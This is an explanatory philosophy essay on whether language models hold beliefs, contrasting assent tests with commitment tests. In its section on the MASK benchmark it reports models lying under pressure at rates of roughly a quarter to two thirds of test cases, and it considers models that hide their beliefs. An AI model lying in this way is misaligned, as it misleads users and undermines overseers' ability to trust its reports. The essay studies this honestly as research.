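# Do Large Language Models Hold Beliefs? Tests by Assent and Tests by Commitment

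## What is being asked when we ask whether a model believes something

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how text tends to continue. Most people meet one as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and describe it as they would a person, saying that it knows some things and wrongly believes others. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "believes" is the right word. Anyone who uses it needs a way to tell which claims a particular model believes. Under an assent test, a model counts as believing a claim if it says yes, or something equivalent, when asked whether the claim is true. Under a commitment test, it counts as believing the claim only if it also accepts, uses or defends other claims that a believer would be committed to.

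Assent tests and commitment tests can give different results. Suppose someone asks a model, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", and the model says yes. The same person then asks where the national parliament sits, and the model says Sydney, though it sits in Canberra. On an assent test, the first answer is enough to attribute to the model the belief that Canberra is the capital. On a commitment test that includes the question about parliament, the model fails, and the tester does not attribute the belief. This is weaker than concluding that the model believes Canberra is not the capital, which nothing in the exchange suggests.

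The model's failure is not clear-cut. A claim here is what a sentence puts forward as true or false, so "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" make the same claim. One claim entails another when the second must be true if the first is. That Canberra is the capital of Australia entails that Australia has a capital, but not that its parliament sits in Canberra. Amsterdam, for example, is the capital of the Netherlands, but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague. The model's two answers conflict only if we also assume that Australia's parliament sits in its capital. A person could give the same two answers, sincerely believe the first and be wrong about parliament. A tester who fails the model is therefore assuming something about what believers ordinarily go on to accept, and that assumption needs its own defence.

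### From a question to an answer

How much the "yes" is worth depends partly on where it comes from. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how a language model processes text in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises each list layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. Numerical weights on the network's connections determine how the lists are revised. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these weights to reduce the error in the model's predictions, often over trillions of words.

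Suppose that after the Canberra question the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" a probability of 0.05, and divides the rest among all other tokens. This distribution is not yet an answer. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes the two loops needed to turn such distributions into a conversation (*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, 2024). An inner loop draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

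Because the inner loop draws at random, the same model would answer "No" to the same question about one time in twenty, so a tester has to decide whether to count a single drawn answer or the probabilities behind it. The outer loop makes the model's earlier "Yes" part of the input for the question about parliament. The probabilities might differ in a fresh conversation, which raises the question of whether the believer, if there is one, is the model or the model plus this conversation.

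The weights fix these probabilities whether or not anyone ever asks about Canberra, just as the structure of a glass fixes that it would break if someone dropped it. Philosophers call this a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions even if the conditions never arise. Some of them hold that believing something consists in having the right pattern of dispositions. It takes a further argument to get from the 0.90 to a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a claim is believed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that the model assigns its probabilities to tokens, which are usually smaller than a claim, and that these probabilities measure how likely a word is to appear in a text. They still think one can build a credence from the probabilities of assenting and dissenting answers.

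How a model responds to the Canberra question also depends on how far its training has gone. A base model, which has been trained on text alone, has no particular tendency to answer questions. It might follow the Canberra question with another quiz question, since a good deal of text runs that way. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, explains that developers got round this by placing a hidden passage before the user's words. The passage introduced a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gave a few sample questions with correct answers. After such a passage, the most likely continuation of a question is a correct answer. If the passage had introduced a schoolboy who is hopeless at geography, the most likely continuation might well have been a wrong answer.

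Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, makes the answering habit permanent. Developers typically train the base model on sample requests and good replies. Then people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The result is the assistant that most users know.

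### Storing, imagining and merely saying

Hofweber and colleagues reject as too simple a quick argument that such an assistant has beliefs. The argument is that the assistant reliably gives the right capital for almost any country, so it knows the capitals, and whoever knows something believes it. But people can learn about the world from a dictionary, and can learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow. The dictionary and the snow carry information without knowing anything, and so does a gazetteer. If a gazetteer lists Canberra as Australia's capital on one page and puts the parliament in Sydney on another, readers would conclude that it contains a misprint and would not ask which city it believes is the capital.

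Belief also differs from other ways of representing the world, such as imagining, because its standard of correctness is truth. Hofweber and colleagues draw this distinction with the example of someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. The imagining is not defective for being false, but a belief with the same content would be, even if it made the person more confident in the kitchen.

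They use this to argue that base models have no beliefs, even if the models represent the world. A base model's job is to match the text it learned from. Some people have mistakenly written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a base model that gives "Sydney" a modest probability after "The capital of Australia is" is doing its job properly. An accurate internal picture of the world may help with this job, but a false and simpler picture would do equally well if it predicted the text equally well. So none of the model's internal states are defective merely because they are false, and on this account none of them are beliefs.

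Fine-tuning might change that. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and Hofweber and colleagues think that such states can acquire truth as their standard and so become beliefs. They also raise the worry that raters reward what they take to be true. In the 2022 paper, Shanahan gave fine-tuning much less weight, describing a fine-tuned assistant as still a model of how human text continues, slightly skewed towards words that raters would approve of. Millière and Buckner criticize a related inference, which they call the "redescription fallacy", that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens. A training objective shapes a system but doesn't fully describe what the system ends up doing, and fine-tuning adds further objectives.

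On the function-based account, neither kind of test can establish whether a model is capable of belief. Two models could have identical weights even if one got them by learning to match text and the other through training for truthfulness. Only the second could have beliefs in the sense of Hofweber and colleagues. Yet the two would answer every question alike, so no test based only on answers could distinguish them. Someone who holds this view can still use the tests to find out which claims a model believes, but must first use its training history to determine whether it can have beliefs at all.

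A person can say "yes", or any other words, without putting them forward as true, for instance when reading aloud. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but makes no sense as an assertion, apparently because asserting something implies that you believe it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models are sensitive to this. The models were told that a character, Robin, had uttered such a sentence, and were asked whether what Robin said made sense. They accepted the sentence far more often when Robin was only reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment than when Robin asserted it. The difference averaged 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the difference was only 6 and 15 points,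 respectively.

So the models distinguish asserting from reciting when they judge somebody else. Further experiments suggest that they do this by recalling the paradox, which some of them name in most of their written reasoning, rather than by working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say. None of this shows that a model's own "yes" is an assertion. It may be closer to a line an actor speaks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

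Whether there is a belief behind the "yes" matters in practice, most plainly for deciding whether a model has lied. The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the most commonly accepted definition of lying as asserting something that one believes to be false, with the intention of deceiving one's audience about it. A model that puts the parliament in Sydney has said something false, but it has lied only if it believed otherwise, so nobody can build a lie detector for models without some account of what they believe. Attributing beliefs to a model can also help us predict what it will do. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an agent so disordered that an observer learns nothing from its response to one situation about its response to another, and concludes that it can't really be described as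 having beliefs. If the belief about Canberra guides only the answer to one wording of one question, attributing it to the model adds little to the observation that the model gives that answer.

### Shanahan's caution, and the debate in 2026

The best-known early warning against this vocabulary is Shanahan's 2022 paper, which appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In its example, which is close to the Canberra case, a person and a simple question-answering system both say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model at the system's core has learned that "Burundi" is a likely word after a certain string, which Shanahan argues is different from knowing where Burundi is. Likewise, "little" is the likely word after "Twinkle twinkle", though there is no fact there to know. The model can be said to store knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But to have beliefs, a system must be able to revise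 what it says in light of evidence from the world, and the simple question-answering system could not do this.

Many readers took this as a claim that language models are *just* text predictors and can never believe anything. Two years later Shanahan rejected that reading. The point had been about when the word "believes" is apt, and on this view it applies primarily to creatures that find things out and adjust. Unlike a chatbot that only exchanges text, a person who is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look. The need for caution about the word lessens gradually as developers add images, then actions such as retrieving web pages or running code, then a body or an avatar. An assistant that can look up where the Australian parliament sits, and correct itself, already has some of this ability to find things out and adjust, but how much is debatable because a web search returns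 largely more text.

By 2026 the debate had shifted from whether models could have beliefs at all towards what would count as evidence that they do. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025) calls the recent arguments that models cannot have beliefs misguided and treats the question as an empirical one. Millière and Buckner's survey still covers the whole range of opinion. Some regard attributing beliefs to models as a category mistake or a useful fiction. At the other end, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that if we can literally say that a model answers questions, we are entitled to attribute to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Other philosophers take a position in between, granting that models represent the world but doubting that states which change with the wording of a prompt are stable enough to be beliefs.

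Researchers also disagree about whether to look for beliefs in a model's internal activity or in its behaviour. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property such as truth from a model's internal activity. They found that pushing the activity along the directions the probes identified reliably changed what the models did, but they report only moderate coherence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such methods too fragile to settle the matter and want to ground the inquiry in behaviour.

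The most direct behavioural evidence so far comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model about several hundred uncertain cases, such as whether a given player in a party game is secretly the werewolf, and framed the request in 16 different ways for each case. Some requests called for a probability and others for a decision. From some of the answers they inferred a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did much worse for weaker models. In highly capable models, then, saying "yes" is closely connected with other behaviour, at least for decisions this simple. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic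 could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

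## Belief as saying yes when asked

W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's *The Web of Belief* (1978), a short introduction to how people form and revise their opinions, treats believing as a disposition. It compares giving someone a belief to charging a battery, which can then produce a spark for as long as the charge lasts, even if it never does. Someone who believes that Hannibal crossed the Alps is disposed, "among other things", to say yes when asked whether he did. Quine and Ullian think that, for most purposes, assenting to a sentence when asked is enough to count as believing it is true. This criterion fails if the person doesn't understand the language or wants to deceive the asker. It also misses beliefs that people don't know they have, which matter to psychiatrists.

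Quine had earlier used assent for a harder task, in a thought experiment about a linguist translating a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit". To check, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations, with and without rabbits, and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. The linguist therefore has to know which sounds or gestures count as assent. To find out, Quine suggests repeating speakers' own statements back to them, since people usually agree with what they have just said.

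The linguist's results depend on two unknowns, what the speaker means by the sentence and what the speaker believes, and assent alone cannot settle both. The linguist therefore assumes that the speaker can see the rabbit, and so believes it is there, which reveals something about meaning. Someone testing a language model can learn something about its beliefs by assuming instead that it means by "capital" what everyone else means.

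The best-known formulation of the step from assent to belief is the disquotational principle, named for removing the quotation marks from the sentence a speaker accepts. In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), Saul Kripke applies it to "a normal English speaker" who "on reflection, sincerely assents" to a sentence. A speaker who assents in this way to "London is pretty" believes that London is pretty. On a stronger version, a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence, sincerely and on reflection, if and only if the speaker has the corresponding belief, so a failure to assent shows a lack of belief. Kripke thought the simpler version self-evident when taken as intended, though he expected some astute reader to find a qualification he had missed.

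### Whether the conditions carry over to models

Kripke uses "normal speaker" to mean someone who uses a sentence to mean what English speakers ordinarily mean by it. Current chatbots plainly put English words together as normal speakers do. It is harder to establish whether they mean the same things by them, and a tester who doubts it can do little except ask more questions. The model that accepts Canberra as the capital of Australia but puts the parliament in Sydney might be wrong about the parliament, or it might have an odd understanding of "capital". The tester can't tell which from its first "yes". So even an assent test relies on answers to some related questions, if only to establish that the model and the tester mean the same things by their words.

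The words "on reflection" exclude people who assent to something they don't mean because they are inattentive or briefly confused. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, which is the nearest counterpart to reflection. This reasoning can change the result, as it did when Zheng and colleagues asked models about Robin. If a model's immediate answer is "yes" and its answer after reasoning is "no", the second counts for more under the principle.

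Sincerity, which excludes lying, acting and irony, is the hardest condition to apply to language models. We normally assume that people are sincere unless they have a motive to lie or are visibly performing. Fine-tuning trains a model to give the replies that raters prefer, and it does not clearly separate speaking for itself from giving a suitable reply.

Reticence, by contrast, has an obvious counterpart in language models. People keep quiet about their beliefs out of shyness or to avoid offence, and models decline certain questions because developers train them to.

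Even when a speaker meets all these conditions, the principle can attribute beliefs that look contradictory. Kripke's example is Jones, who uses "Cicero" and "Tully" correctly but doesn't know that they name the same Roman. Jones assents to "Cicero was bald" and to "Tully was not bald". The principle attributes both beliefs to him, and he could not work out by logic alone that one of them must be false. A tester who attributes beliefs sentence by sentence therefore cannot assume that the results will be consistent, even for a perfectly reasonable person.

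### Turning the probability of "yes" into a credence

Hofweber and colleagues have developed a version of the assent test for language models, called the Minimal Assent Connection, that produces a credence. Suppose somebody asks a model, "Is it the case that Vancouver is the capital of British Columbia?" (The capital is Victoria.) The model's probabilities for what comes next might be as follows.

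| Kind of answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other assents, such as "yeah" or "indeed" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| Other dissents, such as "never" | 0.05 |
| Evasions and refusals | 0.25 |

Write $Q_p$ for the question whether a claim $p$ is the case. The simplest proposal is that the model's credence in $p$, written $cr(p)$, is the probability of "yes" after that question:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid Q_p)$$

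This gives 0.50, which is too low, because someone who answers "indeed" is also assenting. A tester could tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", or could block all other words and rescale the two probabilities that remain. Hofweber and colleagues would rather not, because this alters either the model or the question, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. Instead they add up the probabilities of all the answers in a set $AS$ of assenting answers:

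$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in AS} P(s \mid Q_p)$$

In the example, $as(p)$ is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. Some assents, such as "I couldn't agree more", are several tokens long. The probability of such an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Whoever compiles the set must avoid counting a reply twice, since the probability of "Yes" already includes the probability of every longer reply that begins with "Yes". This means $as(p)$ also counts some replies that reject $p$, such as "Yes, a lot of people think so, but they're wrong."

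The figure of 0.60 is still too low, because a quarter of the probability goes to evasions. A reply that an AI model cannot discuss such matters tells us about the model's training and nothing about its view of Vancouver. If evasions stayed in the total, a model would seem to doubt everything that its developers had taught it to avoid. Hofweber and colleagues therefore define a matching sum over a set $DS$ of dissenting answers,

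$$ds(p) = \sum_{s \in DS} P(s \mid Q_p)$$

which is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 here, and take assent as a share of assent and dissent together:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

Since nobody has a complete list of ways to assent, they also offer a "Yes-No approximation" that counts only the words "yes" and "no". In the example, it gives 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. How close the approximation comes in general has to be checked for each model.

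Counting only assent and dissent works better when a model refuses to answer than when it doesn't know the answer. Quine and Ullian distinguish disbelief, which is believing that a sentence is false, from nonbelief, which is having no opinion. Their example of nonbelief is whether Boston has an even number of Paul Smiths, a question to which the natural reply is "I don't know". Suppose that a model gives this reply with probability 0.98, assents with probability 0.016 and dissents with probability 0.004. The formula again gives a credence of 0.80, the same as for Vancouver, though this model hardly ever assents. A tester could guard against this by reporting how much probability the formula discarded.

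Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases such as "I am certain that it is" out of the sets, although these are surely ways of assenting. They also leave out weaker phrases such as "it is doubtful". Their reason is that a speaker should say "I am certain" only if the speaker's credence is very high. Testing whether models use such phrases appropriately means comparing the phrases with the credence, which would be partly circular if the phrases had already helped to determine it. Hofweber and colleagues suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where the first half is an assent and the second is a comment on the speaker's own state. If a model hedges nearly everything it says, leaving these phrases out means the formula has to rely on the few answers without a hedge.

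Suppose we ask the same model the negated question, "Is it the case that Vancouver is not the capital of British Columbia?", and the formula gives 0.40. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so the rules of probability require the two credences to sum to 1. These sum to 1.20. On the account of Hofweber and colleagues, the model still has both credences, but the excess of 0.20 counts against its rationality. They regard coherence as a norm that a rational believer ought to meet, not as a condition for having credences.

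This is sensible to say about people, whose beliefs are often not fully coherent. Quine and Ullian observe that people sometimes go on assenting to sentences that contradict each other, because the contradiction isn't always obvious. But the contradiction in the Vancouver case is very obvious, and the definition sets no limit on incoherence. A model with a credence of 0.99 in both claims would have two very strong beliefs according to the formula, yet an observer who knew about both could not predict where the model would send a letter addressed to the provincial government.

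### What the number measures

The formula uses the model's probabilities immediately after the question, before any reflection. If the model reasons first, the probability that it ends on "yes" is an average over all the pieces of reasoning $r$ that it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write them:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{question}) \, P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question}, r)$$

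No one can list every $r$, so a tester runs the model many times and counts the answers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes this as one of three common ways to measure a model's confidence. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, the tester infers a credence of about 0.95. A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or read off the probability of "True" after a statement, which is close to what the Minimal Assent Connection does. Keeling and Street think there is a distinct possibility that credences attributed by such methods are generally wrong, even if models do have credences.

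One reason for doubt is that a credence, as Keeling and Street note, is normally understood as a mental state that combines with a person's desires to cause, and so explain, what the person does. The 0.80 for Vancouver cannot explain why the model tends to say yes, because it only measures that tendency. To explain anything, it would have to be connected with some other behaviour, as the degrees of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred were connected with decisions. Hofweber and colleagues themselves describe a stronger belief as one that is harder to give up when it meets new evidence or conflicts with other beliefs, but their formula does not measure how hard it would be to dissuade the model about Vancouver. They assume that a model with a high probability of assent would also be hard to dissuade, which may well be true of many models but needs checking.

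### Discarding answers that don't hold steady

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model lies by comparing its answers to different prompts. It contains 1,500 test cases, each built around a claim such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%" (it was 11.4 per cent). One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to draft a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same claim neutrally, telling the model only that it is a helpful assistant. If the model's response to the first prompt contradicts its neutral answer, the benchmark records a lie.

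This works only if the neutral answer expresses a belief, so Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two questions about related details. Another language model classifies which side each reply takes, counting a phrase such as "some people say" as taking no side. If the tested model lacks the knowledge or gives conflicting answers, the benchmark records "no belief", and no answer the tested model gives about that claim under pressure can count as a lie.

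The researchers tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Among the best known, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, and no model was explicitly honest in even half of the examples. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched those from the automatic procedure 86.4 per cent of the time. Later models may score quite differently.

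The rule about "no belief" has a large effect on these figures. The model with the lowest rate of lying, 13.1 per cent, was a version of Llama 3.2 with only a billion weights. It was explicitly honest in just 13.9 per cent of examples and either evaded the question or had no consistent belief in the remaining 73 per cent, so its low rate of lying does not show that it was truthful. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Ren and colleagues take this as support for treating belief in models as a proper object of study.

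Asking the same question three times is still an assent test, but it turns a matter of degree into all or nothing, partly by luck. Suppose a model never evades and says yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, with each trial independent of the others. The probability of three yeses in a row is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, and the probability of three noes is less than 0.01. Over many runs of the whole procedure, judging by the three repeats alone, the model would count as having a belief in about half the runs and no belief in the rest. If it said yes 95 per cent of the time, the probability of three yeses would rise to 0.86.

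The two questions about related details test for more than assent. Ren and colleagues say that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also use that fact elsewhere, and will give directions to Paris if someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. Commitment tests treat belief the same way. For yes-or-no claims, their procedure therefore combines the two kinds of test. The direct answer determines which belief to attribute, and the related answers can only cancel that attribution. A model that gave correct directions to Paris but failed the direct question would get no credit for the directions. For claims about quantities, the procedure has no related questions and simply repeats an assent test.

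### Saying yes for other reasons

A model might answer "yes" to every question with a probability of 0.99. The formula would then give it a credence of 0.99 that Vancouver is the capital and also 0.99 that it is not. Repeating the questions would not help, because the model would almost always give the same answers.

People have a mild tendency to agree with whatever a question puts forward. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and one estimate puts the effect at around 10 per cent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five models by rewording several thousand questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the first option 63 per cent of the time. When the question became "Is this clause valid?" or its equivalent, GPT-4o said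 yes only 37 per cent of the time. The other four models moved in the same direction. A tester who treats assent as belief would therefore conclude that GPT-4o believes most of these claims or rejects most of them, depending only on the wording.

Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The published counts for the wording "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" do not support this. Answering "no" to that question means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, but it would have said it 2,129 times if it had kept to its answers from the neutral version. Braun reports an increase because the paper compares 1,476 with 1,265, the number of times GPT-4o chose the other option in the neutral version. Comparing the matching answers shows that under this wording, too, all five models rejected the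 claim more often than in the neutral version. That looks more like a reluctance to accept whatever claim the question puts forward, though it might also come from the neutral version always listing the same option first. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A tester can correct for a general leaning towards yes or no by also asking the negated question and averaging:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[cr(p) + 1 - cr(\neg p)\right]$$

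where $\neg p$ is the negation of $p$. The model that always says yes now gets 0.50 for everything, which seems right for a model whose answers carry no information, and the model in the Vancouver example gets 0.70. But the correction assumes that whoever believes a claim will reject its negation. It amounts to a very small commitment test.

A model trained to please raises a different problem, because its answers depend on who is asking. Ren and colleagues mention earlier evaluations in which models changed their answers to suit different audiences. Neutral questions help because they do not hint at what the asker would like to hear, but they cannot remove the influence of the raters who shaped the model. If those raters had wrongly thought Vancouver was the capital and rewarded that answer, the model would give it even when asked neutrally. We could not tell from its "yes" whether it had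 come to believe the answer or had only learned that people approve of it.

Role-playing is even harder to rule out. A prompt that tells the model to play a schoolboy who is bad at geography changes the probability of "yes" and therefore the credence that the formula assigns. Hofweber and colleagues put nothing before the question, and the MASK benchmark includes only the line about a helpful assistant, but a helpful assistant is arguably a role too. The same worry arises when a model reports its confidence. Keeling and Street quote the computer scientist Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who pointed out that a model could give well-judged probabilities just by imitating a person who does so.

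After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues tried to get it to drop its role. They sent a follow-up meant to remove the pressure and gave it a chance to admit that it had lied. Among replies the benchmark had classed as either honest or a lie, the model's later answer matched the label in 83.6 per cent of cases. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes have stayed in character. The agreement is some evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary, but the admissions are also answers to a question, so anyone who distrusts the model's "yes" has the same reason to distrust them.

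The formula fails when a model lies. If a model believes that Vancouver is the capital but wants to hide this, and so assents with a probability of 0.05 and dissents with a probability of 0.95, the formula assigns it a credence of 0.05. Hofweber and colleagues accept this. They say that their account captures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's responses to questions, and that it won't work for models that have learned to answer contrary to what they believe. They add that it is unclear how to make sense of lying in models, since it may be impossible to identify a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces.

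That candid reply is a larger concession than it seems. In Kripke's principle, assent indicates a belief that the speaker holds whether or not anyone asks, and the assent must be sincere because people can misreport their beliefs. If models have only revealed belief, they have nothing to misreport, so the sincerity condition is unnecessary. If they have another kind, the formula may be measuring the wrong thing.

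The MASK benchmark takes a middle position by treating a model's answers to neutral questions as the best evidence of its beliefs. It counts a model as lying when what it says under pressure contradicts those answers. This defines lying without looking inside the model, and it catches any model that is candid when it has nothing to gain. But a model that told the same lie in answer to the neutral questions, and kept its related answers consistent with that lie, would be scored as honest but mistaken.

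We can usually judge what people believe by what they do as well as by what they say. Besides the Hannibal example, Quine and Ullian give the example of believing that frozen food will thaw on the table. Someone who believes this leaves frozen food out only when they want it thawed. Even if they denied the belief to everyone who asked, anybody who watched them cook for a week would know they had it.

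## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Someone may be able to state a belief but do nothing else with it, the reverse of the cook who denies a belief but acts on it. The philosopher Stephen Stich describes such a person, Mrs. T, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Mrs. T worked for Stich's family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and in her sixties she often told the story and explained its effect on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though she seemed to reason as well as ever. She forgot how the Senate differs from the House, then what a president does, and then who George Washington was.

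Some weeks before Mrs. T died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley. "Oh, McKinley was assassinated," she said. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead. She no longer knew what an assassination was, whether people die of it, or what dying is. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

Mrs. T would pass an assent test no matter how many times she took it. Stich asked people whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost everyone said no. He gives this result little weight, because people's judgments about such cases can change with the framing of the question. A defender of assent tests could also reply that Kripke's principle doesn't cover Mrs. T, because she no longer knew what "assassinated" meant. But that was discovered only by asking her about death and assassination, as a commitment test would.

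Milder cases are common. Stich points out that most literate Americans over the age of seven will affirm that E = mc². His own son did so at eight. Stich was strongly inclined to think that this belief was radically different from the one his son would express in the same words if he stayed interested in science for another decade or two. The boy lacked a large set of further beliefs about energy, mass and light.

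In 1978, Stich proposed two marks that distinguish beliefs from other information in the mind. One is conscious access, meaning that people can normally say what they believe. The other is inferential integration, meaning that a belief readily combines with other beliefs to produce new ones. The rules of grammar that people rely on to understand speech have neither mark. Suppose your mind uses a certain rule, and a linguist convinces you that if people use this rule, a famous theory is wrong. You won't conclude that the theory is wrong, because the rule in your mind doesn't combine with what the linguist told you. An assent test checks for something like conscious access, and a commitment test checks for inferential integration.

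Stich's own description complicates the claim that Mrs. T had only the first. He supposes that her illness erased her other beliefs and left the one about McKinley unchanged. If she had regained the belief that assassinated people are dead, she would have concluded that McKinley was dead. Her belief about McKinley could still combine with others, but she had almost no others left.

A tester can separate these possibilities by supplying the missing information. The tester can tell the model that put Australia's parliament in Sydney that the parliament sits in the capital, then ask again. If the model now answers Canberra, it had lacked that information. If it accepts the information and still answers Sydney, its "yes" about the capital isn't affecting its answer about the parliament as a belief would.

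### What a believer is disposed to do

Dispositional accounts hold that using a belief is part of having it. In 1984, Robert Stalnaker defined believing a claim as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires, whatever they are, if that claim and your other beliefs were true. Someone who believes Australia's capital is Canberra and wants to photograph the capital will tend to book a flight to Canberra. Someone with the same belief who wants to make a tourist look foolish will say that the capital is Sydney. Stalnaker's definition correctly counts both people as believing that the capital is Canberra, whereas an assent test would misclassify the second.

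This definition is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it requires some idea of what the chatbot wants. If we suppose that it wants only to answer correctly, it can satisfy this desire by saying "Canberra" when asked, so the definition amounts to an assent test. Many models can now also book flights or send letters, and these models must do more than give the right answer to meet the definition.

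Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives a fuller list of what believers are disposed to do. He models belief on personality traits. Being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting a pattern of getting angry at small provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight, and so on. He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a trait or a belief its dispositional stereotype. The dispositions come in three kinds, shown here for his favourite example and for the Canberra case.

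| Kind of disposition | "There is beer in the fridge" | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Saying so when asked; going to the fridge for a beer | Saying so when asked; sending a letter for the government there |
| Cognitive | Concluding that there is beer in the house | Concluding that Sydney is not the capital |
| Phenomenal (to do with conscious experience) | Feeling surprise at finding no beer | Feeling surprise at a map that marks Sydney as the capital |

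On this account, to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. That includes the feeling of agreeing with a sentence, since people sometimes agree with words they don't really understand.

Because matching is a matter of degree, some people are in between believing something and not believing it. Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her husband and criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs. Yet she is afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. A credence of 0.6 would misdescribe her, because she is confident in some moods that he smokes and in others that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she is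 disposed to act, think and feel in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

On this view, assent is one disposition among many. An assent test checks only that disposition, while a commitment test checks several from the same pattern. Checking one is often enough with people because, as Schwitzgebel observes, those who fit part of a stereotype tend to fit the rest. Someone who sincerely says there is beer in the fridge, for example, will usually go there to get one. Researchers have to measure how often a model's "yes" comes with the rest of the pattern, as Smolin and Wilder did for simple decisions.

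Failing to show a disposition doesn't always count against a belief. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer any to a guest because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel excuses such failures and considers whether their common feature is that they are contained, meaning that Joe would fit the stereotype again if the guest left or someone defused the bomb. He doubts that this is an independent rule, but it is a useful guide with models. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital only while it plays a schoolboy who is bad at geography, a tester can excuse the failure because it is contained. If the answer changes whenever someone rewords the question, the failure isn't contained, and it counts against the belief that the capital is Canberra.

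Interpretationism, a related view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has the beliefs assigned to it by the interpretation that best makes sense of its behaviour and predicts it, without appeal to a stereotype. The interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together, and the system's inner workings matter only as causes of its behaviour. Schwitzgebel gives the extreme case in a recent paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. If a thing made of solid balsa wood acted in every situation exactly like someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, it would believe that too, even if no such thing is physically possible.

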